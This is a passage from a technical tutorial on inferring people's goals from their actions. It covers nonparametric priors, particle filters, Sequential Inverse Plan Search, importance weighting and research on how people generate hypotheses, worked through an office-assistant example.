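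Exchangeability makes the sampling in step 4 simple, because the algorithm can treat any action as if it came last. But it ignores the order of the actions, which is useful evidence. If the user opens an ambiguous invoice in the middle of an hour spent on the dispute, the prior still favors the tax return, which has more actions overall. Šošić and colleagues show that exchangeability also prevents the model from making sensible predictions. In a new situation, Michini and How's model predicts the next subgoal from how often each one occurred before, regardless of where the agent is.

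One remedy is to group larger units, such as sessions instead of clicks. Shuffling a user's sessions loses much less information than shuffling their clicks, so exchangeability is a milder assumption for Choi and Kim and for Nakahashi and colleagues, who take this approach. It requires knowing where each session begins and ends, and it does not help when one session serves two goals.

A sticky prior makes the current goal more likely to continue. In a simple version, the builder adds a bonus to the count of the goal that the previous action served. If that action served the dispute and the bonus is 10, the probabilities in the restaurant example become 0.25 for the tax return, 0.65 for the dispute, 0.05 for the budget and 0.05 for a new goal. Fuller versions use a hidden Markov model, in which each goal has its own probabilities for which goal comes next. A hierarchical Dirichlet process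 defines all these probabilities over one shared, unlimited set of goals. Without it, a dispute that follows the tax return and a dispute that follows the budget would always count as different goals.

The extra structure takes more computation. Šošić and colleagues describe hidden Markov models from 2014 and 2015 that leave the number of goals open, and note that each sampling step in the later one involves several rounds of inverse reinforcement learning. Their own model, similar to the approach in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* (2009), makes actions that are close together more likely to share a group. Closeness can be measured in time if the agent's goals change, or in location if they don't. They report that their model did better than Michini and How's on every task they tried.

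### What has replaced these methods

Nonparametric priors are no longer the standard choice for this problem. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues combined such a prior with a newer form of inverse reinforcement learning in 2021, and that most methods for multiple intentions handle only discrete states. Computation is the main obstacle in larger or continuous settings.

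*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) returns to a fixed number of goals. It uses a recurrent neural network that reads the history of an episode and estimates which goal is active at each step. The network can capture switches that a sticky prior cannot, such as when an agent gives up after hitting several barriers, because it can count them.

They tested it on recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. With three goals, which they interpreted as finding water, going home and exploring, the average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method, or about 8 percent more probability per move on average. They chose three goals partly because the fit leveled off from four onward. This is a sensible way to choose for a maze, but it requires fitting the model several times and doesn't give the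 probability that the next episode will contain a new goal. They also had to set the penalties against rapid switching by hand, using positive values for the mice and zero in the other experiments.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) describes a system that needs neither a preset number of goals nor a Bayesian prior. It groups similar trajectories, then learns a reward for each group. It did better than a method that needs the number in advance, which the researchers tested with assumed numbers of 3, 6 and 12. But the researchers treat different strategies for the same task as different behaviors, so the number of groups isn't necessarily the number of goals. Two people who do the same thing for different reasons would probably end up in one group.

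### An unknown number of goals is not unknown content

A prior that allows infinitely many goals removes the need to fix the number of goals in advance, but not the need to specify what those goals could be. When the Chinese restaurant process starts a new group, the group's goal is drawn from a base distribution, which the builder has to specify.

| Method | What it groups | Where a new group's goal comes from |
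|---|---|---|
| Michini and How | Single actions | The states that the demonstrator visited |
| Choi and Kim | Trajectories | Weights on predefined features, eight of them in the *Mario* game |
| Nakahashi and colleagues | Paths to one destination | The 63 possible lists of one to three items |

In the *Mario* game, the features include collecting coins, killing enemies and moving left or right. The method might put someone who plays to find hidden rooms in a separate group, but it could describe that player's goal only in terms of these features, for example as avoiding coins and preferring to move left.

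Without "arrange a trip", the other 19 goals in the office example all give the booking page a likelihood of 0.001, so the average for a new goal is also 0.001. Every row of the table then has the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the restaurant probabilities. The assistant assigns the flight search to the tax return with probability 0.5 and to a new goal with probability 0.1, but the new goal would be one of the 19 and would explain the search just as badly as the tax return does.

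A grammar of goals can serve as the base distribution, which leaves both the number of goals and their length open, but someone still has to define the grammar's basic terms. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers from the data which combinations of features to use, but each combination is a conjunction of simple features that the builder has already defined.

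If the builder makes the base distribution extremely broad, each goal in it starts with very little probability. When it contains 20 equally probable goals, including the trip, one visit to the booking page makes the trip more probable than the three existing goals combined, but when it contains a million, that takes four travel actions. After three, the existing goals combined are still about four times as probable as the trip. A sampler that draws new goals from the base distribution would also need a million draws, on average, to draw the right one.

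## Tracking goals and partial plans with a particle filter

The sampling methods in the last section work on a finished record of actions. An office assistant has to respond while its user is still working, and rerunning such a method after every click would take too long. A particle filter, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and updates them after each new observation. In goal inference, each particle contains a goal and often a partial plan for reaching it.

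### From prior to posterior with ten particles

A basic particle filter works as follows.

1. Draw a fixed number of particles from the prior and give them equal weights.
2. Extend each particle to the next time step, for example by adding an action to its plan.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the new observation under that particle, then divide all the weights by their sum.
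4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample. This means drawing a new set from the current one, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then making the weights equal again.
5. Go back to step 2 when the next observation arrives.

In the invoice example from the first section, the tax return had a prior of 0.5, the budget 0.3 and the supplier dispute 0.2. Suppose the filter draws ten particles, five with the tax return as their goal, three with the budget and two with the dispute. These particles have no plans to extend. The table shows their unnormalized weights after the user has opened the March invoices and filtered them by one supplier.

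| Goal | Particles | Weight of each | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 5 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Budget | 3 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Supplier dispute | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.72 |

The shares equal the exact posterior only because the ten particles happened to match the proportions of the prior. About 11 percent of the time, ten random draws would include no dispute, and the filter would split all the probability between the other two goals.

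Drawing goals from a different distribution can reduce this risk, as long as the weights correct for the difference. Let P be the target distribution and Q the proposal distribution, from which the filter actually draws. For any quantity f,

Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

so draws from Q give the right average under P if each carries the factor P(x) / Q(x). This factor is the importance weight. If the filter draws the three goals equally often, their starting weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 divided by one third, or 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Three particles of each goal then give the same shares as before, and the chance that ten draws miss the dispute falls to under 2 percent. The correction works only for guesses that Q can produce, because a goal that never appears has no weight to adjust.

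*State Estimation*, a tutorial from 2026, derives the particle filter by applying this idea one step at a time. Let xₜ be what a particle adds at step t, and let oₜ be the new observation. The target probability of the whole particle changes by a factor proportional to P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × P(oₜ | xₜ), and the probability of drawing it changes by a factor of Q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, oₜ). Dividing the first by the second gives

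wₜ = wₜ₋₁ × P(oₜ | xₜ) × P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) / Q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, oₜ)

If the filter extends its particles by sampling from the model, Q equals P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) and cancels, so each weight is multiplied only by the likelihood, as in step 3. A filter can instead use the new observation when extending each particle, but it then has to compute the full ratio.

The weights become more uneven over time. *Efficient Learning of the Parameters of Non-Linear Models using Differentiable Resampling* (2021) describes this as inevitable. Without resampling, one particle ends up with nearly all the weight, and most of the computation goes to particles that hardly affect the answer. A common measure of the problem is the effective sample size, which *vSMC* (2013) credits to Liu and Chen (1998):

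effective sample size = 1 / Σ w²

Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have squares that add up to 0.54, so their effective sample size is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. Three equal weights would give 3, and one particle with all the weight would give 1. The ten particles in the table give about 3.7.

Resampling adds random error, so a filter can wait until the weights are uneven enough to justify it, as *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) explains. In the invoice example, the tax return still has a probability of 0.13, but resampling ten particles would eliminate it about a quarter of the time. If goals never change, no later observation can restore that goal.

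A high effective sample size also doesn't indicate whether any particle contains the right goal. If all ten particles contain the tax return, each observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the effective sample size stays at 10 even if the user is in the middle of a dispute.

### An agent that plans a little at a time

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Tan and colleagues developed to infer goals when an agent's plans can fail, computes its likelihoods by simulating how the agent plans.

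The simulated agent starts with a search budget, which limits how many states it may examine before it has to act. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. With the main settings, there is a 5 percent chance of a stop signal at each point in the search, and the search ends at the second signal. The average budget is 38 states, and very short or very long searches are unlikely.

Within that budget, the agent uses a randomized version of A* search, a standard planning algorithm. A* gives each state an estimated total cost f, which is the cost of reaching it plus a rough estimate (the heuristic) of the cost from there to the goal. The simulated agent picks the next state to examine with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), whereas ordinary A* always picks the state with the lowest f. At the main setting, γ = 0.1, one extra unit of cost makes a state about 22,000 times less probable,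 so much of the variation comes from the budget and from ties between equally promising states.

When the search stops, the path to the last state it selected becomes the agent's partial plan. The agent follows this plan until it ends or leads to an unexpected state, then draws a new budget and searches again.

An agent like this can make mistakes that it cannot undo. In Doors, Keys & Gems, one of the test environments, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. If the heuristic measures distance and ignores doors, a short search can lead the agent to spend its only key on the first of two doors, leaving the gem out of reach. The Boltzmann-rational agent described in the first section knows the true length of every route, so it makes errors only in choosing single actions.

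### Sequential Inverse Plan Search, step by step

SIPS runs this agent model inside a particle filter.

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior. Give the particle the known starting state, an empty plan and a weight of one.
2. When a new observation is due, compute the effective sample size. If it is below a set fraction of the number of particles (one quarter in the main tests), resample, then try to improve each particle with one of the two rejuvenation moves explained below.
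3. Work out each particle's next simulated state from its previous state and action.
4. If the particle's plan already covers this time and state, leave it alone. Otherwise, draw a search budget and extend the plan toward the particle's goal.
5. Read the next action from the plan.
6. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation given the simulated state.
7. Normalize the weights. A goal's probability is the total weight of the particles that contain it.

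Step 4 accounts for most of the saved computation. If a particle's partial plan is six actions long, the recognizer doesn't need to plan for that particle again until those six actions are over, unless something unexpected happens. It also never needs a complete plan for every goal in advance. This shortcut is justified because the model assumes that the observed agent puts off planning in the same way.

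The weight in step 6 contains only a likelihood because the earlier steps sample from the agent model. The recognizer compares each observed state, such as the agent's position, with the particle's simulated state. Tan and colleagues assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate, so a particle one square away gets a likelihood about 3,000 times lower than one at the observed position. Even a particle with the right goal can lose nearly all its weight if its plan takes a different route from the agent's. It may stay on that route for many steps because it continues from its own simulated state.

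The rejuvenation moves repair such particles. Both use the Metropolis-Hastings rule, the accept-or-reject step of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

One move changes the goal. It favors goals that the heuristic places close to the latest observed state, and then simulates a new trajectory from the beginning. With a uniform prior, the probability of accepting new goal g′ in place of g is the smaller of 1 and

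[Q(g) / Q(g′)] × [likelihood of the observations under the new trajectory / likelihood under the old one]

Suppose resampling has eliminated every particle whose goal is the supplier dispute, and the user then opens the supplier's contract. The heuristic might propose the dispute with probability 0.6 and the tax return with probability 0.2. If the new trajectory makes the observations five times as probable, the ratio is (0.2/0.6) × 5, or about 1.7. Because this is above 1, a tax-return particle that receives this proposal always switches.

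The other move keeps the goal and changes the plan. It picks a time close to when the simulated trajectory departed from the observed one, and replans from there in a way that makes another departure less likely. The acceptance rule corrects for how the time and the new plan were chosen. This move helps when an agent walks past a key and turns back for it, since few particles would have predicted that detour.

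### Accuracy and computing time

Tan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for every goal before it observes anything. Most of the environments had too many states to process in full, so an "unbiased" version sampled states at random. An "oracle" version sampled states only from the test trajectories, which no real assistant could do because it would have to know the user's actions in advance.

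The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first at the midpoint of a trajectory, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

| Environment | Goals | SIPS | Unbiased baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.56 (2.6 s) | 0.42 (0.2 s) | 0.44 (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.60 (7 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.84 (4.2 s) | 0.49 (64 s) | 0.80 (2.1 s) |
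| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |

In Intrusion Detection, an agent attacks up to ten computer servers, and each goal is a particular set of attacks. The environment has about 10³⁰ states, and the unbiased baseline sampled only 250,000 of them. SIPS was 38 times faster, but this means little because the baseline's guesses were random. SIPS also examined about 19 times fewer states, which is a fairer measure of the saving because the two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages.

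A better comparison is with a planner-based recognizer adapted from Ramírez and Geffner, which ran on the same machine as SIPS. It always ranked the true goal first at the midpoint in Intrusion Detection, but took 330 to 374 seconds per step. SIPS was somewhat less accurate but about 12 times faster, averaging 28 seconds per step. That average includes its 375-second startup time. After startup, each step took 6.6 seconds, which is still slow for an assistant that has to keep up with someone's clicks.

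When SIPS was wrong, it was often very confident. On inefficient trajectories in Intrusion Detection, the true goal's probability at the midpoint averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. We would expect these figures if four-fifths of the cases had a probability near 1 and the rest had one near 0. The average was no higher three quarters of the way through, so later observations didn't correct the errors. The filter had probably lost every useful particle for the true goal. These tests used 10 particles per goal and no rejuvenation moves, which the researchers found hard to tune and which add planning time.

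### Failed plans and human judgments

Tan and colleagues did use rejuvenation for their examples of failed plans. In one, the agent ignores two keys at the bottom of the maze and spends the key it is carrying on the first door to the blue gem. SIPS correctly inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem, and still did after the agent got stuck. The oracle baseline favored the red gem. The planner-based recognizer went back to treating all three gems as equally likely, because its likelihood assumes that the agent can still reach its goal.

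In a pilot study, eight people (five, according to the paper's supplement) judged ten trajectories in this environment, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the oracle baseline. SIPS and the baseline differed most clearly when the agent turned back for a second key. People's judgments and SIPS's estimates shifted to the blue gem, while the baseline's estimates still favored the yellow one. The baseline models noise in single actions, which makes undoing a recent step fairly probable.

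A larger study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), further supports this result and adds two other kinds of mistake to the model. The agent can slip and take an action it did not plan, or it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it means to spell "pear". The judgments of 18 people on 16 trajectories in Doors, Keys & Gems correlated at 0.87 with the inferences of a version that included planning mistakes and slips.

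The researchers chose the model's settings to maximize that correlation, so 0.87 is probably a little high, although they did the same for the competing models. When the only mistakes were slips, simpler models matched people's judgments slightly better, so planning limits seem to matter mainly when an agent has to backtrack or gets stuck.

Tan and colleagues also tested SIPS on behavior that its own agent model did not generate. The figures below were taken three quarters of the way through a trajectory.

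| Source of the behavior | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed agent model | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal agent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The results for people are encouraging, since the recognizer had no information about how they plan. But the people knew their goals exactly and worked on small puzzles, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary office work. The choice of heuristic also mattered in Block Words. When the agents estimated distance to the goal reasonably well but SIPS modeled them as only counting unmet conditions, its accuracy fell to 0.33, with chance at 0.20. Anyone building a recognizer therefore needs some idea of what the observed people find promising, as well as how far ahead they plan.

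### Ten particles for every goal

Every test of SIPS used a fixed set of 3 to 20 goals. With 10 particles per goal, the 20 goals in Intrusion Detection needed 200 particles. If there are M equally probable goals and the filter draws N particles at random, the chance that at least one has the true goal is

1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ

With 20 goals and 200 particles, the chance that at least one particle has the true goal is above 0.9999. With 20 optional subgoals, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the chance for 200 particles falls to about 0.0002. Keeping 10 particles per goal would take more than ten million particles. The goal-changing move doesn't solve this problem, because it computes a heuristic distance for every goal on the list before proposing one.

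SIPS therefore reduces the computation for each goal, but it still needs more particles as the list of goals grows, and planning is still computationally hard in the worst case. Tan and colleagues name the finite goal set as a limitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later extended the filter to open-ended goal spaces by proposing goals from the observed actions.

Their version also changes the agent model by giving each particle a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action. A short search updates the policy at each step. An action that differs slightly from the best one still has some probability under the right goal, so a particle no longer has to predict the agent's exact route.

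### Inferring a goal from a single scene

Sometimes a recognizer has no sequence of actions to filter. A colleague who finds an abandoned desk with the March invoices open and a complaint half written can still guess what the person working there was doing. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of inference using importance weights but no particle filter.

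To compute the likelihood of a scene under a goal, their method has to consider every path the agent could have taken from a possible starting point, through the observed state, to the goal. It weights each path by how probable it is for an approximately rational agent, then divides that weight by the path's length, because on a long path the observer could have seen the agent in many other states.

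An earlier method simulated complete journeys and discarded those that missed the observed state. It reportedly used more than 300,000 samples per goal on a 7 by 7 grid. Chandra and colleagues instead start at the observed state and sample forward to the goal and backward to a possible start, so every path passes through the observed state. The backward search samples plausible previous states more often, and importance weights correct for this. The search also has a fixed chance of stopping at each step, and further weights correct for the paths cut short.

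Their method needs only 10 samples per goal, which they describe as up to 30,000 times more efficient. That figure probably overstates the gain on the simple grid, where the older method's average error with 10 samples was 0.063, compared with 0.026 for the new one. The error ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The advantage is clearer in harder tasks. In a maze with keys, where the observer saw the agent holding none, the error was 0.41 for the older method and 0.11 for the new one. In a block-stacking task the errors were 0.99 and 0.36, so the new method's error was still substantial with 10 samples.

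The method's inferences correlated strongly with judgments from 200 people. However, it scores every possible goal separately, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling goals with Markov chain Monte Carlo instead.

### When nearby goals predict similar behavior

A particle filter can handle infinitely many goals if similar goals lead to similar actions. *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025, revised 2026) tracks an agent that moves across a plane toward an unknown circular region. Each particle contains the region's center and radius and the agent's arrival time. All three are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible goals.

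"Rao-Blackwellized" means that the filter samples some unknowns and calculates the others exactly. Here it samples the goal, and each particle's estimate of the agent's motion comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a predicted position with a noisy measurement. Unlike SIPS, the filter doesn't have to use separate particles for different possible paths to the same goal.

In 100 simulated trials with 1,200 particles, the final estimates were off by an average of about 0.23 meters for the goal's position and 0.73 seconds for the arrival time. Apart from random disturbances, the simulated agent followed the same law of motion that was built into the recognizer, moving toward the goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, so the test was much easier than following a person through a building.

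The filter works with so few particles because a particle half a meter from the true goal predicts nearly the right motion, so the filter keeps it to guide the search. Office goals have no natural distance between them. A particle for "prepare the tax return" would help the filter find "dispute an invoice" only if the builder could define a distance between goals that predicts how people act.

When Wang and colleagues resample, they copy the best particles and scatter the rest at random so that the filter can recover a goal it has lost. The random particles get the same weight as the copies, even though the filter has not compared them with earlier observations, so the weights only approximate posterior probabilities until more observations arrive.

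Wang and colleagues also warn against reducing the particles to one answer. If three goals that are far apart have almost equal weights, the most probable one is wrong about two thirds of the time, and their average may be a place where the agent has no reason to go.

### Filters that replace their goals

Some recent robots still use particles with fixed goals. *HINT-Blimp* (2026) describes a robotic blimp that infers a person's intent from several kinds of cues. The blimp draws its candidate goals from the scene at the start, and each particle keeps its candidate throughout. This is reasonable when the scene contains only a few things the person could want.

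In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the set of goals change. Their system helps a user steer a robot arm with a joystick in a kitchen-like setting. A language model repeatedly proposes goals that suit the current scene, so after the user opens the oven, the new particles might include the goal of putting food in it. The researchers treat earlier systems with fixed lists of goals as a special case in which the filter proposes goals only once.

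The likelihood compares the direction of the user's joystick input with the motion that would serve each goal. A goal gains more weight the closer the two directions are. The robot helps only when a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and its commands then count for only a tenth of the arm's motion. If the user's input points away from the motions for all the goals, the robot stops helping. This catches some cases where the true goal is missing from the list, but not that of a user reaching for an unlisted cup beside a listed sponge.

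A new goal's starting weight is the share of the language model's proposals that named it. This treats the proposal distribution as the prior in the importance-weight formula. If the model proposes cleaning the plate twice as often as opening the cabinet, cleaning starts out twice as probable, whether or not users want it twice as often.

Twelve people tried the system, and eleven preferred it to steering the arm unaided and to two other assistance systems. With it, participants succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered unaided, but they spent less time operating the joystick. Fu and colleagues did not test the same filter with a fixed list of goals, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from updating the list rather than from other parts of the system.

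## Generating candidate goals from observed actions, as people do

With millions of possible goals, a particle filter needs a better source of candidates than random draws from the prior. People seem to have one, since someone who sees a colleague open the March invoices can think of two or three explanations within seconds, without going through a list. Psychologists have studied how people come up with such hypotheses and found errors that a recognizer that worked the same way would probably make too.

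### One hypothesis leads to the next

*Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) tries to explain why, in earlier experiments, people's judgments often came close to Bayes' rule when experimenters listed the possible explanations, but showed systematic errors when people had to think of the explanations themselves. It proposes that people consider one hypothesis at a time, usually move from it to a similar one, and stop after a limited number of steps.

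The model is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. If a question mentions a hypothesis, the chain starts there, and otherwise it starts from a random draw from the prior. It moves from the current hypothesis G to a proposed one, G′, with probability

min(1, P(G′ | O) / P(G | O))

The judged probability of a hypothesis is the share of the chain's steps spent at that hypothesis. In a short chain, this share depends on the starting point.

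In the invoice example, the supplier dispute has a posterior probability of 0.72, the budget 0.15 and the tax return 0.13. An observer who starts with the dispute, and is equally likely to think of either alternative next, stays with the dispute about 80 percent of the time. An observer who starts with the tax return always moves on, because both alternatives are more probable. People are therefore less likely to generate other goals after a good first guess than after a poor one.

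This predicts that the examples mentioned in a question will change people's estimates even when the question covers the same possibilities. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue come from a gastrointestinal disease. Mentioning food poisoning and stomach flu as examples should raise the estimate, because the chain starts on probable gastrointestinal diseases. Mentioning stomach cancer should lower it, because the chain starts on an improbable disease and soon moves away, often to a disease that isn't gastrointestinal.

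To test the prediction, Dasgupta and colleagues told 59 participants that a scene contained an object, such as a pillow. Participants had 20 seconds to estimate the probability that the scene also contained something whose name began with a given letter. Some questions gave only the letter, and others added examples. Typical examples, such as an armchair for the letter A, raised the estimates, and atypical ones, such as an airplane, lowered them. In a second experiment with 180 people, atypical examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones made no significant difference.

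If the errors come from stopping early, they should grow when people have less time or attention. The experiments only partly supported this. When participants had only five seconds, faster answers showed a larger effect of typical examples but not of atypical ones. When they had to remember three digits while answering, the effect of atypical examples grew but that of typical ones did not. The experiments also don't test whether people move from one hypothesis to a similar one, because the model fitted to them proposed all hypotheses equally often. In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (2023), Bramley, Zhao and colleagues argue on more theoretical grounds that people develop new models of the world by making small changes to the ones they have.

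The model also predicts that people give too much probability to their first guesses and to hypotheses close to them, so an observer who starts with the tax return may go on to consider other tax tasks. It predicts, too, that people are more confident in an explanation someone else gives them than in the same one when they think of it themselves, because finding it makes them consider alternatives. Earlier studies had found this difference. A builder who shows annotators an inferred goal and asks whether it is right can therefore expect them to agree with it more often than they would name it themselves.

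### How many guesses are worth making

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how many samples a person should draw before deciding. Suppose there are two possible goals and the more probable one has posterior probability p. An ideal observer picks that goal and is right with probability p. An observer who draws one goal from the posterior and chooses it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 when p = 0.7.

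Vul and colleagues assume that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. On average the ideal observer is then right 75 percent of the time, and an observer who guesses blindly 50 percent. For an observer who draws an odd number k of samples and goes with the majority, the average works out as

3/4 − 1 / (4(k + 2))

One sample gives 67 percent of the possible improvement and three give 70 percent, so samples after the first add little.

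Sampling also takes time that could go to other decisions. Suppose a correct decision earns one point and a wrong one loses one, and let r be the time needed to act divided by the time needed to draw one sample. The best number of samples is then close to √(r − 1) − 1. One sample is best for r below about 10, as Vul and colleagues report. The best number rises to about 9 for r = 100 and about 31 for r = 1,000.

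They also point to signs that people decide this way. In one earlier experiment, people learned to sort items into two categories. Their average answers matched a Bayesian model that considers every possible sorting rule, but individual answers looked as if each person had adopted only one or a few rules, with more probable rules proportionally more common. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had drawn a different conclusion from similar data on predictions of everyday quantities. They argued that if two samples per person are enough to explain the data, that explanation is a different theory from the Bayesian one.

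The main limitation for someone building a goal-inference system is that Vul and colleagues assume people can already draw hypotheses from the posterior, which is the hard part when nobody can list the possible goals. Their calculation can be used to decide when to stop drawing hypotheses, but it doesn't provide a way to generate good ones.

### What comes to mind first

People may find good initial candidates by relying on what has been common and useful before. In *How We Know What Not To Think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on which actions people consider and concluded that, by default, people think of actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) found support for the role of value in nine experiments with 3,972 people. When people choose what to do, the options they think of first depend on stored estimates of value,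 which take less effort to use than working out how well each option suits the current situation.

This shortcut should make some possibilities hard to think of. The three studies in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) found that adults often treat immoral or irrational actions as impossible unless they stop to reflect. This usually does no harm when people are solving their own problems, since few good solutions are immoral, but it could do more harm when they are explaining someone else's actions. For example, an observer who sees a user edit the March invoices may never consider that the user is hiding a theft. This example goes beyond the studies' findings, which concern the actions people consider possible rather than the goals they infer.

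### Completing the subgoals already visible

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned fast, experience-based guesses into an algorithm. They assume that people know which subgoals tend to go together. Once an agent has achieved one subgoal, such as boiling water, an observer can quickly think of another that would complete a familiar goal, such as adding tea. An office assistant could do the same with counts from past sessions. If 60 percent of users who filtered by one supplier went on to write a complaint, the assistant would propose a dispute as the candidate goal 60 percent of the time when it saw that filter. Drawing a candidate this way takes about the same time however many goals there are.

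The generator, the program that makes these guesses, supplies the proposal distribution Q. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine the generator with Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the particle filter from the previous section. The open-ended version does the following at each new action.

1. Draw N new goals from the generator, given the latest state and action.
2. Simulate how an agent with each new goal would have planned from the beginning, and compute the likelihood of everything observed so far.
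3. Give each new goal a weight equal to its prior times this likelihood, divided by its probability under Q.
4. Extend the plans for the goals kept from earlier steps, and multiply their weights by the likelihood of the latest action.
5. Resample the whole collection down to N particles.
6. Merge particles with the same goal, adding their weights.

The filter can recover a goal it has lost, because the generator may propose it again and step 2 compares it with the whole record of actions. Repeating that comparison at every step could make the total time grow with the square of the number of actions, but in practice the growth is closer to linear because the program can reuse likelihoods it has already computed.

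In Block Words, their block-stacking game, words read from top to bottom and the subgoals are partial words. The generator first measures how much the tower the agent just added to resembles a word, using a model of which letters tend to occur together. If the tower is nine times as probable under this model as a random tower of the same height, the generator completes it 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it checks whether the agent moved the last block to reach one underneath, and tries to form a word with a block from there. If that fails too, it picks any tower on the table, favoring the more word-like ones.

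In one of the paper's examples, the agent puts I on top of N and K, which brings the word "pink" to mind. Then the agent puts T on top of P. "Pink" is still a natural way to complete the tower, but someone spelling it would now have to take T off again, so the move makes little sense for that goal.

The table adds made-up numbers and two competing words. Suppose L was under T, so an agent spelling "link" had to move T out of the way. The filter has drawn ten goals, and all three words explain the earlier moves equally well.

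| Goal | Draws | Prior | Q | Weight of each draw | Share before T moves | Likelihood of T on P | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Link | 3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Think | 2 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The generator proposed "pink" most often, but dividing by Q removes that advantage, and "pink" starts with the smallest share. After the next move, its share falls to 0.03. Resampling ten particles from these shares would eliminate "pink" about 71 percent of the time. The new tower, T on P, hardly resembles part of a word, so the generator would probably use the L that the agent has uncovered to propose "link" again.

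The generator first picks a tower at random, so the true Q for a word is a sum over all the towers that could have led to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead divide by the word's probability given the tower that the generator picked. This is correct on average only if every tower it might have picked could lead to that word. Suppose the generator is equally likely to pick either of two towers, and only one can become "pink", with probability 0.5. The true Q is 0.25, but the filter divides by 0.5, so "pink" gets half the weight it should. When there are only a few towers, the filter can compute the full sum instead.

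### The Block Words study

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm as a model of how people infer goals. Each of 100 participants saw 8 of 16 scenarios and typed in any guesses they liked, knowing only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. In the earlier study by Alanqary and colleagues, participants had chosen among five listed words. The video paused several times so that participants could add or remove guesses, and the researchers assigned each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n. Participants earned a bonus if their guesses included the right word, but the bonus was smaller the more guesses they listed.

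The scenarios covered four conditions. In the first, completing the visible letters was enough. In the second, the agent's moves made some natural completions irrational, as with "pink". In the third, the first moves suggested one word but were steps toward another. In the fourth, the goal was a long or uncommon word, such as "chump".

The researchers compared people's guesses with three models: the full algorithm, the generator without inverse planning, and exact inference over all the words that the blocks could spell (145 to 807). To measure how similar two sets of guesses were, they took the lower and higher of the two probabilities for each word, then divided the sum of the lower ones by the sum of the higher ones. If one person splits their probability evenly between "pink" and "link" and another between "pink" and "think", the score is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 0.33.

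| Compared with people's average guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Another half of the participants | 0.44 |
| Generator with inverse planning | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Generator alone | 0.30 to 0.32 |

The individual conditions are more informative than these averages. In one scenario, the agent put M on top of F, which shifted people's guesses toward "take" and away from "make" and "fake". It had the same effect on both models with inverse planning, but not on the generator alone. Across the scenarios with irrational completions, people were considerably more accurate than the generator alone. This is good evidence that people consider whether the agent's actions make sense for a goal, rather than just completing words.

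Other scenarios suggest that people don't consider the whole dictionary either. When the goal was "chump", the agent's moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely, and most participants didn't think of "chump" until the last step. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability two steps earlier. The full algorithm with two particles was as late as the participants because the generator rarely proposed "chump".

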